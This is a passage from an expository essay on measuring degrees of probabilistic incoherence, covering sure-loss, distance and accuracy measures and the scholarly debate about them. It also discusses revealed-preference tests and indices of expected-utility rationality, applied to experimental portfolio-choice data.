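Here is the proof. The lowest profit over all states equals the lowest average profit over all probability functions *p*, because an average can't be lower than its lowest item and *p* can put all its weight on the state with the lowest profit. L(*q*) is therefore the maximum over *b* of the minimum over *p* of the average profit. The average profit is linear in *b* and in *p*, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum and minimum without changing the value. Once *p* is fixed, the bookmaker does best by staking the whole dollar on the event with the largest gap between Ann's credence and its probability under *p*, selling her the ticket if her credence is too high and buying it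 if her credence is too low, which makes the average profit equal to that gap.

L can therefore be interpreted without betting. If L is 0.05, some coherent assignment is within five percentage points of every one of Ann's credences, and every coherent assignment differs from at least one of them by five points or more.

If the rules limit each bet to one ticket instead of limiting the total, the same argument gives the smallest achievable sum of the gaps. For Ann that sum is 0.10, the same result as dividing by the largest stake. Every coherent pair from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.50, 0.50) achieves it, so this measure doesn't determine which of her two credences to correct.

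### Distance and accuracy

The most common distance measure adds up the squares of the gaps:

I(*q*) = the minimum over *p* of Σ (*q*(Eᵢ) − *p*(Eᵢ))².

The coherent pair nearest to Ann's is (0.55, 0.45), so her incoherence is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones with the same total.

This measure is closely connected to accuracy. The squared-error score, or Brier score, is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores mean greater accuracy.

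| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.410 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

Moving to the nearest coherent pair, (0.55, 0.45), improves Ann's score by 0.005, her degree of incoherence, whatever the weather. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the shortest path from her credences to the line of coherent pairs meets the line at a right angle. Her score in each state is the squared distance from her credences to one end of the line, which equals 0.005 plus the squared distance from (0.55, 0.45) to that end.

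No other change would guarantee her a larger improvement. If some pair of credences beat hers by more than 0.005 in both states, it would also beat hers by more than 0.005 on average, using weights of 0.55 for rain and 0.45 for no rain. Her average score with these weights is 0.500, and the lowest possible average is 0.495, which (0.55, 0.45) achieves. So we can interpret her degree of incoherence as the accuracy she could have gained for certain by changing her credences.

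The last step uses strict propriety, a property of the squared-error score. A score is strictly proper if an agent with probability *p* for an event expects the best score from a credence of exactly *p*. For squared error, the expected score of a credence *x* is *p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*², which is lowest at *x* = *p*. Other strictly proper scores have their own distances, defined as the expected score of Ann's credences according to *p* minus the expected score of *p* itself, for the *p* that makes this difference smallest. This distance also equals the largest improvement in score she could have guaranteed.

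The accuracy theorem covers all scores that are continuous, strictly proper and additive over events. Under any such score, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every state, and no coherent set has such an alternative. De Finetti proved the theorem for squared error. In 1998, Joyce used similar results to argue that credences should be coherent because accuracy matters, without mentioning bets.

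Whether Ann's incoherence makes her less accurate depends on the score. If we add up the plain differences instead of their squares, she scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 if it rains and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 if it doesn't. The pair (0.55, 0.45) gets the same two scores, and no pair does better in both states, so she loses no accuracy by being incoherent. But under this score, an agent with a probability of 0.6 for rain would expect a credence of 1 to score best. Defenders of the accuracy argument reject the plain score because it would reward such exaggeration.

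### Comparing judgments about different numbers of events

Suppose ten horses are running and Ben has a credence of 0.12 that each will win. His credences add up to 1.2, so a bookmaker can sell him a ticket on each horse that pays $1 if it wins, and make 20 cents for certain. The nearest coherent assignment gives each horse 0.10.

| Measure | Ann, two events (0.60 and 0.50) | Ben, ten events (0.12 each) |
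|---|---|---|
| Sure loss / total stake | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Sure loss / largest stake | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Sure loss / agent's investment | 0.091 | 0.167 |
| Sure loss / bookmaker's investment | 0.111 | 0.023 |
| Squared distance | 0.005 | 0.004 |

Ben is less incoherent than Ann on three of these measures and more incoherent on the other two. The bookmaker has to trade ten tickets to make 20 cents from Ben, so Ben loses only 2 cents per ticket. Ben pays only $1.20 in total, because tickets on unlikely events are cheap, while the bookmaker risks 88 cents on each ticket.

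Dividing by the total stake also hides faults that aren't the worst. Suppose two people each have credences in rain and no rain for ten cities. The first has credences of 0.60 and 0.50 for one city and is coherent about the other nine. The second has 0.59 and 0.50 for every city. If the weather in one city places no logical limits on the weather in another, L is 0.05 for the first person and 0.045 for the second, so the second counts as less incoherent despite making nearly the same mistake ten times. The second counts as more incoherent if we divide by the largest stake, which gives 0.10 and 0.90, or use squared distances, which are 0.005 and 0.0405.

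These differences matter less when everyone judges the same list of events, but the observer still has to choose between measuring the worst fault and measuring the total. L suits someone who wants to know how far any single credence must be from a coherent assignment, and the sum of the gaps suits someone who wants every fault to count. An average per event would depend heavily on the list, because adding events on which a person is already coherent would lower the average without correcting any fault.

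### Coherence as an ideal

A measure of incoherence is more useful if a lower number is better in some way. Zynda argued in 1996 that coherence can be an ideal for people who will never reach it. He compared it to the specification for a cylindrical part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but a part closer to the specification generally works better, and the specification gives the industry a reason to improve its tools.

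The analogy requires a suitable notion of closeness. Zynda compared people by which parts of their opinions are coherent. He acknowledged that someone whose credences are all numerically close to a probability function could do badly on this comparison, because hardly any part of their opinions may be exactly coherent. The distance measures handle this case better, but we still need a reason to think that being closer is better.

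De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, gave such a reason. They showed that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. If *q*\* is the nearest coherent assignment to *q*, the agent can move part of the way there:

*q*′ = (1 − λ) × *q* + λ × *q*\*, for any λ above 0 and up to 1.

If the score is strictly proper and convex, which roughly means that it penalises further errors at least as heavily as earlier ones, then *q*′ is more accurate than *q* in every state. Moving halfway takes Ann to (0.575, 0.475). Her score is then 0.40625 if it rains and 0.60625 if it doesn't, an improvement of 0.00375 either way. This is three-quarters of what she would gain by becoming fully coherent.

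The result covers only moves along that straight path. Suppose Ann moves instead to 0.20 for rain and 0.81 for no rain. Her squared distance from coherence falls from 0.005 to 0.00005, but if it rains, her score worsens from 0.41 to about 1.30. However, a change that improves accuracy in every state always reduces incoherence, because any move that would guarantee an improvement after the change would have guaranteed a larger one before it.

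To claim that Ann is in some respect better off at (0.20, 0.81), we need the further principle that it is better to give up less guaranteed accuracy. The accuracy theorem doesn't imply this principle, but it has some appeal. Someone who turns down a free $90 seems to make a worse mistake than someone who turns down a free dollar, even if the first person ends up richer. The principle concerns only the size of one mistake, however, so it doesn't imply that the less incoherent person has better credences overall.

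### Credences as guides to action

Staffel also argues that moving toward the nearest coherent credences has practical value because it reduces the sure loss. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, agrees that being open to a sure loss is a defect but denies that the size of the loss measures how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, yet the forecaster's credences lead to better decisions.

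In his main example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent pair of credences is (0.5, 0.5), while the known chances are (0.2, 0.8). Joshua could move his credences halfway toward either pair.

| Credences in heads and tails | Sure loss / total stake | Squared error if heads | Squared error if tails | Expected squared error by the known chances |
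|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.20 (now) | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 (halfway to the nearest pair) | 0.15 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.20 and 0.50 (halfway to the chances) | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Both moves halve the sure loss. Only the move toward (0.5, 0.5) is guaranteed to improve accuracy, but Joshua knows that the other move gives higher expected accuracy. Even the fully coherent pair (0.5, 0.5) has an expected squared error of 0.5, worse than the 0.41 of the incoherent pair (0.20, 0.50).

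The guaranteed path can also lead to worse decisions. Konek supposes that Joshua must choose between act F, worth 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and act G, worth −1 on heads and 6 on tails. By the known chances, F is worth 3.8 and G is worth 4.6. If Joshua goes by his credence of 0.2 in heads, he chooses G at first, but he switches to F when that credence passes ⅓ on the way to (0.5, 0.5). If he goes by his credence of 0.2 in tails, he chooses F throughout, because he would choose G only if that credence passed ⅔, and it rises only to 0.5. In this decision, reducing his sure loss can lower his expected utility by 0.8 and cannot raise it.

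Konek therefore measures practical value by how far a credence's recommended acts fall short of the best available ones, averaged over the decisions the agent might face. Suppose someone offers Ann a $1 rain ticket at a price *t*, and she buys it if her credence *x* is higher than *t*. If it rains and she didn't buy, she has missed a gain of 1 − *t*. If it doesn't rain and she did buy, she has lost *t*. With *m*(*t*) as the weight given to each price, her shortfall is

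- if it rains: the integral of (1 − *t*) × *m*(*t*) from *x* to 1
- if it doesn't: the integral of *t* × *m*(*t*) from 0 to *x*.

If every price is equally likely, so that *m*(*t*) = 1, these are (1 − *x*)²/2 and *x*²/2, half the squared error. Ann's gain of 0.005 in accuracy is then worth a quarter of a cent, on average, each time someone offers her one ticket of each kind at random prices. She gains this whether or not it rains, even if no bookmaker tries to exploit her. Other weights give other scores, but Konek proves that they are all strictly proper as long as no range of decisions has zero weight. By the accuracy theorem, for any incoherent credences there are then coherent ones that guide action better in every state.

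This replaces the size of a sure loss with something closer to what people want from their credences. It covers only decisions between two acts that depend on whether one event happens, because incoherent credences don't yield a single expected value for more complicated acts. The weights should reflect how likely the agent is to face each kind of decision. Konek considers letting them reflect how much the agent cares about each kind, but rejects this as wishful thinking because the decisions a person cares about most may never come up.

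Accuracy and guidance may also call for different scores, so a move that guarantees a gain in one may not guarantee a gain in the other. Squared error is similar enough to either the logarithmic or the spherical score that some small move guarantees a gain on both scores in the pair. But the logarithmic and spherical scores can conflict with each other. For example, with credences of 0.9 in an event and 0.2 in its negation, no move guarantees a gain on both. Konek states a condition that rules out such conflicts, but he proves this only for a single event and its negation, and he leaves open why an agent's two scores should satisfy the condition.

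### Learning and luck

Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, accepts the argument from sure losses but objects to judging people's rationality by their distance from coherence. He argues that if one person is less incoherent than another, and both update properly on the same evidence, their ranking afterward shouldn't depend on what that evidence was.

In his example, two agents have credences about a coin's chance θ of landing tails, spread over all values from 0 to 1. The spread is coherent only if the area under its curve is 1. Agent A's curve is 1 / (1 − θ), which has an infinite area, and agent B's is 1 / √(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π, so B is less incoherent. They toss the coin once and multiply their curves by the chance of the result, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads. The result alone determines which agent is then more rational. After tails, A's area is still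 infinite and B's is π/2. After heads, B's area is again π/2, but A's curve is flat with an area of 1, so A is perfectly coherent.

The obvious reply is that Bayesian updating normally ends by rescaling the area to 1. Without that step, even a coherent agent can become incoherent. For example, a flat curve becomes θ after tails, which has an area of ½. Babic answers that automatic rescaling would erase the incoherence we are trying to compare. He also notes that statisticians often start from curves with infinite areas, and that a reasonable curve can have an infinite area just because of how they describe the problem.

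His point doesn't depend on unusual curves, however. Suppose Ann and Ben have the following credences about a barometer and the weather.

| Event | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| barometer falls | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| falls, and rain | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| falls, and no rain | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| barometer rises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| rises, and rain | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| rises, and no rain | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Ann's squared distance from coherence is about 0.004 and Ben's is 0.006. Both update by the usual ratio. If the barometer falls, for example, their new credence in rain is their old credence in "falls, and rain" divided by their old credence in "falls". This rule never makes a coherent agent incoherent, but it can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent. If the barometer rises, Ann's new credences in rain and no rain are 0.2 and 0.8, which are coherent, and Ben's are 0.62 and 0.62. If it falls, Ann's are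 0.6 and 0.6, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.8. Ben is then coherent, while Ann's squared distance is 0.02, almost five times what it was before the update.

It seems wrong to say that a falling barometer has made Ann less rational, because the same fault was in her credences all along. Babic concludes that ranking degrees of irrationality at all can be misleading. One could also draw the narrower conclusion that a measure of someone's current incoherence can be correct without predicting their incoherence after they learn something. An observer who cares about their later incoherence can work out the updated credences for each possible observation and measure those too.

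### Trading coherence for accuracy

Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that people with limited time and attention often have to choose between accuracy and coherence. This is compatible with De Bona and Staffel's result, despite the apparent conflict, because their result is about finished sets of credences and Thorstad compares methods of reaching judgments. A method that is more accurate on average may also produce more contradictions.

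For example, a rule called "take the best" judges which of two cities is larger by going through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, starting with the most reliable and stopping at the first one that favours either city. This is quick and never ranks three cities in a circle, but a single clue can outweigh all the others. We could instead require a lead of two clues. Suppose the scores for three cities are as follows, with higher scores suggesting a larger city.

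| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The take-the-best rule ranks C above B and B above A. The new rule favours A over B after five clues, B over C after four, and C over A after two, so its judgments are circular. Thorstad expects the new rule to be more accurate in many settings because it uses more of the evidence. The support for this is general findings about similar rules rather than a test of this one.

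Using several methods creates the same risk. Someone who usually relies on a remembered judgment but sometimes thinks it through again may contradict themselves when they do. They could avoid this by never reconsidering, but then they would keep any judgments that had become false.

The same thing can happen with numerical credences. Suppose it rains on 80% of days like today. A forecaster who always assigns 0.5 to both rain and no rain is coherent and has a squared error of 0.5. One who studies the charts and assigns them 0.85 and 0.25 is as incoherent as Ann, but has an expected squared error of 0.325. Correcting these credences to 0.8 and 0.2 would lower it to 0.32. Studying the charts reduces the expected error by 0.175 and the correction reduces it by 0.005, so a forecaster with time for only one should study the charts.

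Thorstad concludes that anyone who thinks limited agents should be as coherent as possible must explain why coherence should take priority over accuracy and good decisions. The examples don't show how often coherence conflicts with these other goals, and sometimes correcting incoherence takes almost no effort. A forecaster who has already written down 0.85 and 0.25 needs only to notice that they add up to 1.10 and subtract 0.05 from each.

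## Measuring how far a set of choices is from coherent

To measure how incoherent an agent's credences are, an observer needs to know them, and most agents never state any. Often the observer has only a short list of choices from which to infer both the agent's probabilities and its utilities. Economists have tests for whether a single probability function and utility function fit such a list, and measures of how far a list is from passing. Different measures can rank the same two agents differently.

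### Buying claims on states

In a portfolio experiment, the agent divides a budget among claims that each pay a dollar in one state and nothing in the others. Prices change from round to round. Suppose Ann can use tokens to buy claims on rain and claims on dry weather, and unspent tokens are worthless.

| Round | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Ann buys | Tokens spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
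| 1 | 2 tokens | 1 token | 3 rain, 1 dry | 7 |
| 2 | 1 token | 1 token | 2 rain, 10 dry | 12 |

Each purchase is an act. The first, written (3, 1), gives Ann $3 if it rains and $1 if it doesn't. An observer learns more from one purchase than from one choice between two bets, because by taking (3, 1) Ann turned down every other portfolio that 7 tokens would buy.

### Whether any utility function fits

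The most basic test is whether Ann's purchases maximise some utility function over whole portfolios, which need not involve probabilities. A portfolio she buys is "revealed preferred" to any other she could have afforded at the time. If *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, and *y* to *z*, then *x* is also revealed preferred to *z*. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, then *x* cost at least as much as *y* at the prices Ann faced when she bought *y*. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some continuous, increasing and concave utility function over portfolios.

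Ann passes the test. In round 2 she chose (2, 10) when she could have bought (3, 1) for 4 of her 12 tokens, so (2, 10) is revealed preferred to (3, 1). In round 1 she chose (3, 1), but (2, 10) would have cost 14 tokens and she had 7, so that choice doesn't reveal the opposite preference.

Ben fails the test. When rain claims cost 1 token and dry claims cost 2, he buys (2, 4). When the prices are reversed, he buys (4, 2). He spends 10 tokens each time, when the other portfolio would have cost 8, so each portfolio is revealed preferred to the other.

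Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious these contradictions are. To compute it, we treat a portfolio as available only if it cost at most a fraction *e* of what the agent spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the least upper bound of such values). For Ben it is 0.8, and a common interpretation is that he wastes up to 20% of his budget through inconsistency.

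The index can be 1 even though the choices violate GARP, if a rejected portfolio cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Suppose someone buys (2, 2) when both claims cost 1 token, and (1, 3) when the first costs 1 token and the second costs 2. In the first round, (1, 3) would have cost the same 4 tokens, and in the second, (2, 2) would have cost 6 tokens instead of 7. These choices violate GARP, but lowering *e* slightly below 1 removes the first comparison, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the agent always spends its whole budget.

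### Whether one probability fits

Ann's purchases pass GARP, but no single probability of rain can explain them if she maximises expected utility with a concave utility function. Concave means that an extra dollar is never worth more to her when she is richer.

In round 1 she could have given up a little of her payoff in rain for twice as much in dry weather. She was already due to receive more in rain than in dry weather, so an extra cent was worth at least as much to her in dry weather. Refusing the trade therefore makes sense only if she considers rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, with a probability of ⅔ or more. In round 2 she could have exchanged dry-weather money for rain money one for one. She was due to receive $10 in dry weather and only $2 in rain, so refusing makes sense only if she considers rain no more likely than dry weather, with a probability of ½ or less.

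Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a general test of this kind in 2015. As Andrews states it, the observer lists pairs of payoffs from the data, with the larger payoff on the left of each pair. Every state must appear on the left as often as on the right, and so must every purchase. For every such list, the condition requires

(price of left claim 1 / price of right claim 1) × (price of left claim 2 / price of right claim 2) × … ≤ 1.

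Ann's choices include the pairs 3 > 1 from round 1 and 10 > 2 from round 2. Across these pairs, rain, dry weather and each round all appear once on the left and once on the right. The product is (2/1) × (1/1) = 2, so she fails.

To see why the condition is necessary, write *u*′ for the value of an extra dollar. An agent that maximises expected utility and buys some of every claim buys up to the point where

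price = probability of the state × *u*′(payoff in that state) / λ,

where λ is a number that is the same for all claims in one round. When we multiply the price ratios together, the probabilities cancel because the states balance, and the λs cancel because the rounds balance. What remains is a product of ratios of *u*′ at a larger payoff to *u*′ at a smaller one, and if utility is concave, none of these can be more than 1. The harder half of the theorem shows that the condition is also sufficient. If every balanced list passes, some probability function and some concave, increasing utility function rationalise the purchases. A computer can check all the lists at once with a linear program.

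Savage's theorem needs a ranking of every conceivable act, but this theorem works with any finite set of purchases. It does assume that utility is concave, which rules out people who enjoy risk. Ann's purchases are incoherent even without this assumption. In round 1 she could have bought (1, 5) instead of (3, 1) for the same 7 tokens. If dry weather were at least as likely as rain, (1, 5) would stochastically dominate (3, 1), so she must consider rain more likely. In round 2 she could have bought (10, 2) instead of (2, 10), so she must consider dry weather at least as likely. These conclusions contradict each other, so even an agent of Machina and Schmeidler's kind, which has probabilities but need not maximise expected utility, would not make both purchases.

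Some failures of the Echenique–Saito condition don't show that the agent lacks probabilities. Suppose Clara buys (3, 4) when the prices are 3 and 1, and (2, 8) when they are 2 and 1. When rain claims get cheaper, she buys fewer of them and twice as many dry claims. The pairs 3 > 2 and 8 > 4 give a product of 1.5, so she can't be maximising expected utility with a concave utility function, whatever probability she gives rain. But she always buys less of the more expensive claim, so her purchases still fit a probability of ½ if she ranks lotteries by some other rule.

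### Measuring the gap

Afriat's index is 1 for both Ann and Clara, so it doesn't detect the faults in their choices. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2023) attributes this to the fact that the index corrects inconsistent choices by shrinking budgets, but expected utility theory is about the rate at which an agent exchanges money in one state for money in another, which depends on relative prices.

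They measure instead how much an agent's beliefs would have to change from one purchase to the next. When the agent knows the chances, the measure compares the odds behind each purchase with the known odds. When it doesn't, Echenique and colleagues compare the purchases with each other. Let *p*ₖ be the probability function that the agent uses for purchase *k*. The measure is the smallest *e* for which some concave utility function and some probability functions rationalise all the purchases, with

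(*p*ₖ(s) / *p*ₖ(t)) / (*p*ₗ(s) / *p*ₗ(t)) ≤ 1 + *e*

for all purchases *k* and *l* and all states s and t. Ann needs odds on rain of at least 2 in round 1 and at most 1 in round 2. The odds have to change by a factor of 2, so her *e* is 1.

Ann's purchases would also fit if she had misread the price of a rain claim in round 1 as 1 token, or if her tastes had wavered so that a dollar in rain briefly counted double for her. Echenique and colleagues prove that *e* is always the same whether we attribute the error to probabilities, tastes or prices. This is because doubling the probability in the price equation above has the same effect as doubling *u*′ or halving the price. We can't tell from the data alone which of the three went wrong.

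Andrews proposes an index E that relaxes a different part of the condition. It counts one payoff as larger than another only if a fraction *e* of the first is still larger than the second, and E is the largest *e* at which the purchases pass. Ann's pairs were 3 > 1 and 10 > 2. When *e* falls to ⅓, the first pair no longer counts, because a third of 3 is not more than 1. The only other way to pair her payoffs into a violation, 3 > 2 and 10 > 1, is already ruled out at ⅔, because two thirds of 3 is not more than 2. Her E is therefore ⅓, so she passes only if we ignore every difference in payoffs up to a factor of three.

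A simpler approach is to count how many choices the observer must discard before the rest fit. Ann's two purchases conflict, so the observer must discard one, as with her four choices in the earlier example of the five horses. For choices from finite menus, Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester have a finer measure, the "swaps index". It counts the better options the agent passed over, using the ranking that makes this total smallest. Picking the fifth-best item on a menu then counts four times as much as picking the second-best. Echenique and colleagues point out that this doesn't carry over directly to budgets, which contain infinitely many portfolios.

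Small changes to the examples show how the measures differ. A perfect score is 1 for Afriat's index and for E, and 0 for the perturbation *e*.

| Purchases | Afriat's index | Perturbation *e* | Index E | Purchases to discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 of 2 |
| Ann's, but a rain claim costs 1.01 tokens in round 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 1 of 2 |
| Ann's, but she buys (5.99, 6.01) in round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.997 | 1 of 2 |
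| Ann's, but she buys (6, 6) in round 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Clara's | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 of 2 |
| Ben's | 0.8 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |

The perturbation measure does not reflect how much money is at stake. If Ann moves one cent and buys (6, 6) instead of (5.99, 6.01), her *e* drops from 1 to 0, because a utility function with a kink at $6 makes a guaranteed $6 attractive at many odds. Andrews wants a measure that changes smoothly with the agent's choices, and E changes smoothly if all payoffs are positive. But E does not reflect how far the prices were from making the purchases consistent. It gives Ann the same poor score when the price of a rain claim is off by 1% as when it is off by a factor of two. It also ranks Ben above Ann, while Afriat's index and *e* rank him below her. Counting discarded purchases does not measure the size of the error.

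The perturbation measure has the clearest meaning for an observer interested in plausibility judgments, because 1 + *e* is the factor by which the agent's odds would have to move. An observer can learn little from it about what the error costs the agent. Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou provided a measure of that cost in 2020 by extending Afriat's idea of shrinking budgets to more specific theories. Suppose Ann knows that rain and dry weather are equally likely. Her first purchase, (3, 1), then offers the same prospects as (1, 3), which would have cost 5 tokens instead of 7. Her score for consistency with these probabilities and stochastic dominance is 5/7, or about 0.71, although her ordinary Afriat index is 1.

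### How many choices a test needs

Any single purchase is consistent with maximizing expected utility. If Ann's utility is proportional to money and her probabilities are proportional to the prices, every way of spending her whole budget has the same expected utility, so whatever she buys is optimal.

Two purchases may also be a weak test. In Ann's case, no pair of purchases could have violated GARP, because anything she could buy with 12 tokens in round 2 would have cost at least 12 tokens in round 1, when she had 7. The Echenique–Saito condition is more demanding, but she would still have passed it about 77% of the time by picking a random point on each budget line. Andrews rightly says that if an agent passes, no further test of the same data can reject the theory, but this guarantee covers only the recorded choices and is weak when there are few of them.

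Experimenters can make violations easier to detect by choosing budgets that cross, asking for more purchases and adding a third claim. With two claims, every violation of GARP includes a pair of purchases that directly contradict each other, but with three, an agent's choices can form a longer cycle without any such pair. If the agent knows the chances, random behaviour can soon be detected even with a crude test. Suppose two states are equally likely and one claim costs twice as much as the other. Someone who picks a random point on the budget line ends up with more of the expensive claim a third of the time, which is a dominated choice. The chance of avoiding this on 25 such budgets is about 1 in 25,000.

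Long exact tests, by contrast, reject most people who are nearly consistent. Someone who makes a mistake on only 2% of budgets has a 36% chance of getting through 50 of them without one. More budgets can also raise the perturbation *e*, because the agent's worst conflict determines it and each added budget could produce a worse one. Echenique and colleagues therefore recalculate *e* after dropping an observation or two, and warn against comparing its values between studies that used different budgets.

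### People who know the chances

Echenique and colleagues applied their measure to three existing online experiments with large samples of the general population. Each person divided money between two accounts on 25 budgets, and a device then picked one account with equal chances. Because people knew the chances, their beliefs had to fit odds of 1 to 1. The last column below converts the median *e* into the probability the median person would have had to assign to one of the accounts on at least one budget.

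| Panel | People | Mean *e* | Median *e* | Probability used instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CentERpanel, Netherlands | 1,182 | 3.03 | 2.73 | 79% |
| KnowledgePanel, US | 1,119 | 2.48 | 2.53 | 78% |
| Understanding America Study, US | 1,423 | 2.49 | 2.08 | 75% |

Only five of the 3,724 people fitted expected utility exactly. Many had an Afriat index of 1 or close to it, but their values of *e* varied widely. On average, people put more money in the more expensive account on six to nine of the 25 budgets (24% to 36%). That isn't obviously better than random picking would do at a price ratio of two, though the real price ratios varied. People who made more of these dominated choices tended to have a higher *e*, as the theory predicts, but not necessarily a lower Afriat index. For example, someone who always puts everything in the same account satisfies GARP perfectly.

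The medians probably overstate how far people usually are from expected utility, because a single budget can determine a person's *e*. In the KnowledgePanel experiment, everyone faced the same 25 budgets, and 172 people had exactly the same *e*, about 3.59. On one budget, one account cost 4.59 times as much as the other, and putting slightly more in the expensive account is enough to produce that *e*. Echenique and colleagues' statistical test, which relies on further assumptions about the errors, rejected expected utility only at moderate rates. In all three panels, people who were younger, employed or better at cognitive tests came closer to the theory.

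### People who do not know the chances

In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) ran a market experiment without telling the subjects the probabilities. Undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, bet on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 30 red, yellow and blue chips, and on whether a simulated share price would rise, fall or stay about the same. A general sample of US adults made only the share-price bets. Each subject had 20 budgets for each kind of bet they made. The experimenters used simulations to choose budgets that would make the tests hard to pass.

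Ten of the budgets offered claims on "blue" and on "yellow or red", and the other ten offered claims on "blue or yellow" and on "red". The same probability function has to fit the choices from both sets of budgets, and it must make "blue or yellow" at least as likely as "blue". So at the same prices, an agent that maximises expected utility should put at least as much money on "blue or yellow" as on "blue".

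Most subjects satisfied GARP. Most also satisfied a condition from Larry Epstein, who showed in 2000 that an agent with probabilities would never reverse itself between two states the way Ann did. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it shows only that the choices don't clearly conflict with having probabilities. Still, the vast majority failed the test for subjective expected utility. Like Clara, they seem to have failed because of how they responded to prices. They generally bought less of a claim when its price rose, but not consistently enough to fit the theory.

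Caution about unknown chances did not explain the failures. Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule allows for such caution, but it fitted only one subject whom expected utility didn't. Subjects' distance from expected utility was also unrelated to their answers to a standard question about Ellsberg's urns.

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about caution. They analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made purchases on 50 budgets with three states. The subjects knew that state 2 had a probability of ⅓, but not how the other ⅔ was divided between states 1 and 3. A comparison group of 168 people made the same kind of purchases knowing that each state had a probability of ⅓.

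Caution could show up in such data as purchases that satisfy GARP but fit no single set of probabilities. Suppose someone buys (5, 6, 1) at prices of 1, 2 and 3, and (1, 6, 5) at prices of 3, 2 and 1. The first purchase includes more of state 2 than of state 1, although state 2 costs more, so the probability of state 1 would have to be below state 2's ⅓. By the same reasoning, the second purchase requires a probability below ⅓ for state 3. But the probabilities of states 1 and 3 must add up to ⅔, which is impossible if both are below ⅓. The purchases still satisfy GARP because neither portfolio was affordable when the person bought the other. The worst-case rule allows both purchases, for instance if utility is proportional to money and the person considers every probability for state 1 from ⅙ to ½.

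Dembo and colleagues gave each person a budget-shrinking score for each theory. Of the 154 people, 20 (13%) maximised some utility function exactly, and nobody fitted expected utility exactly. A score above 0.9 means that the person wasted less than a tenth of the budget by that theory's standard. The shares of people who scored above 0.9 for each theory were as follows.

| What the purchases have to fit | Share scoring above 0.9 |
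|---|---|
| Expected utility with a probability of ⅓ for each state | 28.6% |
| Fixed weights on the better and the worse of the two uncertain states | 39.6% |
| Probabilities of ⅓ each, with any rule that respects stochastic dominance | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the previous two suits the person better | 50.0% |
| Any rule that treats states 1 and 3 alike and respects the known chances | 68.2% |

The rule in the second row expresses caution if the worse state gets more weight. It fit 42.9% of people better than fixed probabilities did, and 44.8% worse. Letting the probabilities differ from ⅓ hardly improved the fit. These figures suggest that people depart from expected utility in different ways, and that a single probability function describes nearly half of them better than the second-row rule does, even though they depart from expected utility. The comparison group's scores for maximising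 some utility function and for expected utility were very similar, so the unknown chances can't explain most of the inconsistency.

The two experiments may have given different results on caution because subjects in the second could move money into a state with a known chance, while subjects in the market experiment couldn't. The experiments also use different measures, and a rule can bring many people closer to a perfect score without fitting any of them exactly. Another doubt is that the experimenters paid each subject for one randomly chosen round, which in principle lets a cautious person hedge across rounds, much as in Raiffa's argument with the coin. Dembo and colleagues mention an experiment with Ellsberg's bets in which paying this way roughly halved the caution people showed, but they consider hedging unlikely with 50 different budgets presented one at a time.

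### Choices that vary because beliefs vary

All these measures assume that the agent's beliefs should stay the same between purchases. But an agent that learns something between choices may have good reason to choose differently. Suppose Ann checks a barometer each morning, and the reading makes her probability for rain 0.8 on half the days and 0.4 on the rest. An observer who doesn't know about the barometer sees her odds move between 4 and ⅔, a factor of 6. Her *e* could be as high as 5, worse than Ben's, although every choice she makes maximises expected utility given what she knows.

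Lu (2015), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, shows that an observer can recover such beliefs from how often the agent makes each choice. Suppose Ann's utility is proportional to money, and each day she chooses between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and a guaranteed sum. She always takes the ticket if the sum is below 40 cents, takes it on half of all days if the sum is between 40 and 80 cents, and never takes it if the sum is above 80 cents. Her probability of rain must therefore be 0.4 on half of all days and 0.8 on the other half. Someone with no barometer and a constant probability of 0.6 would make the same choice every day at any given sum except 60 cents. In Lu's theory, a better-informed agent's choices vary more.

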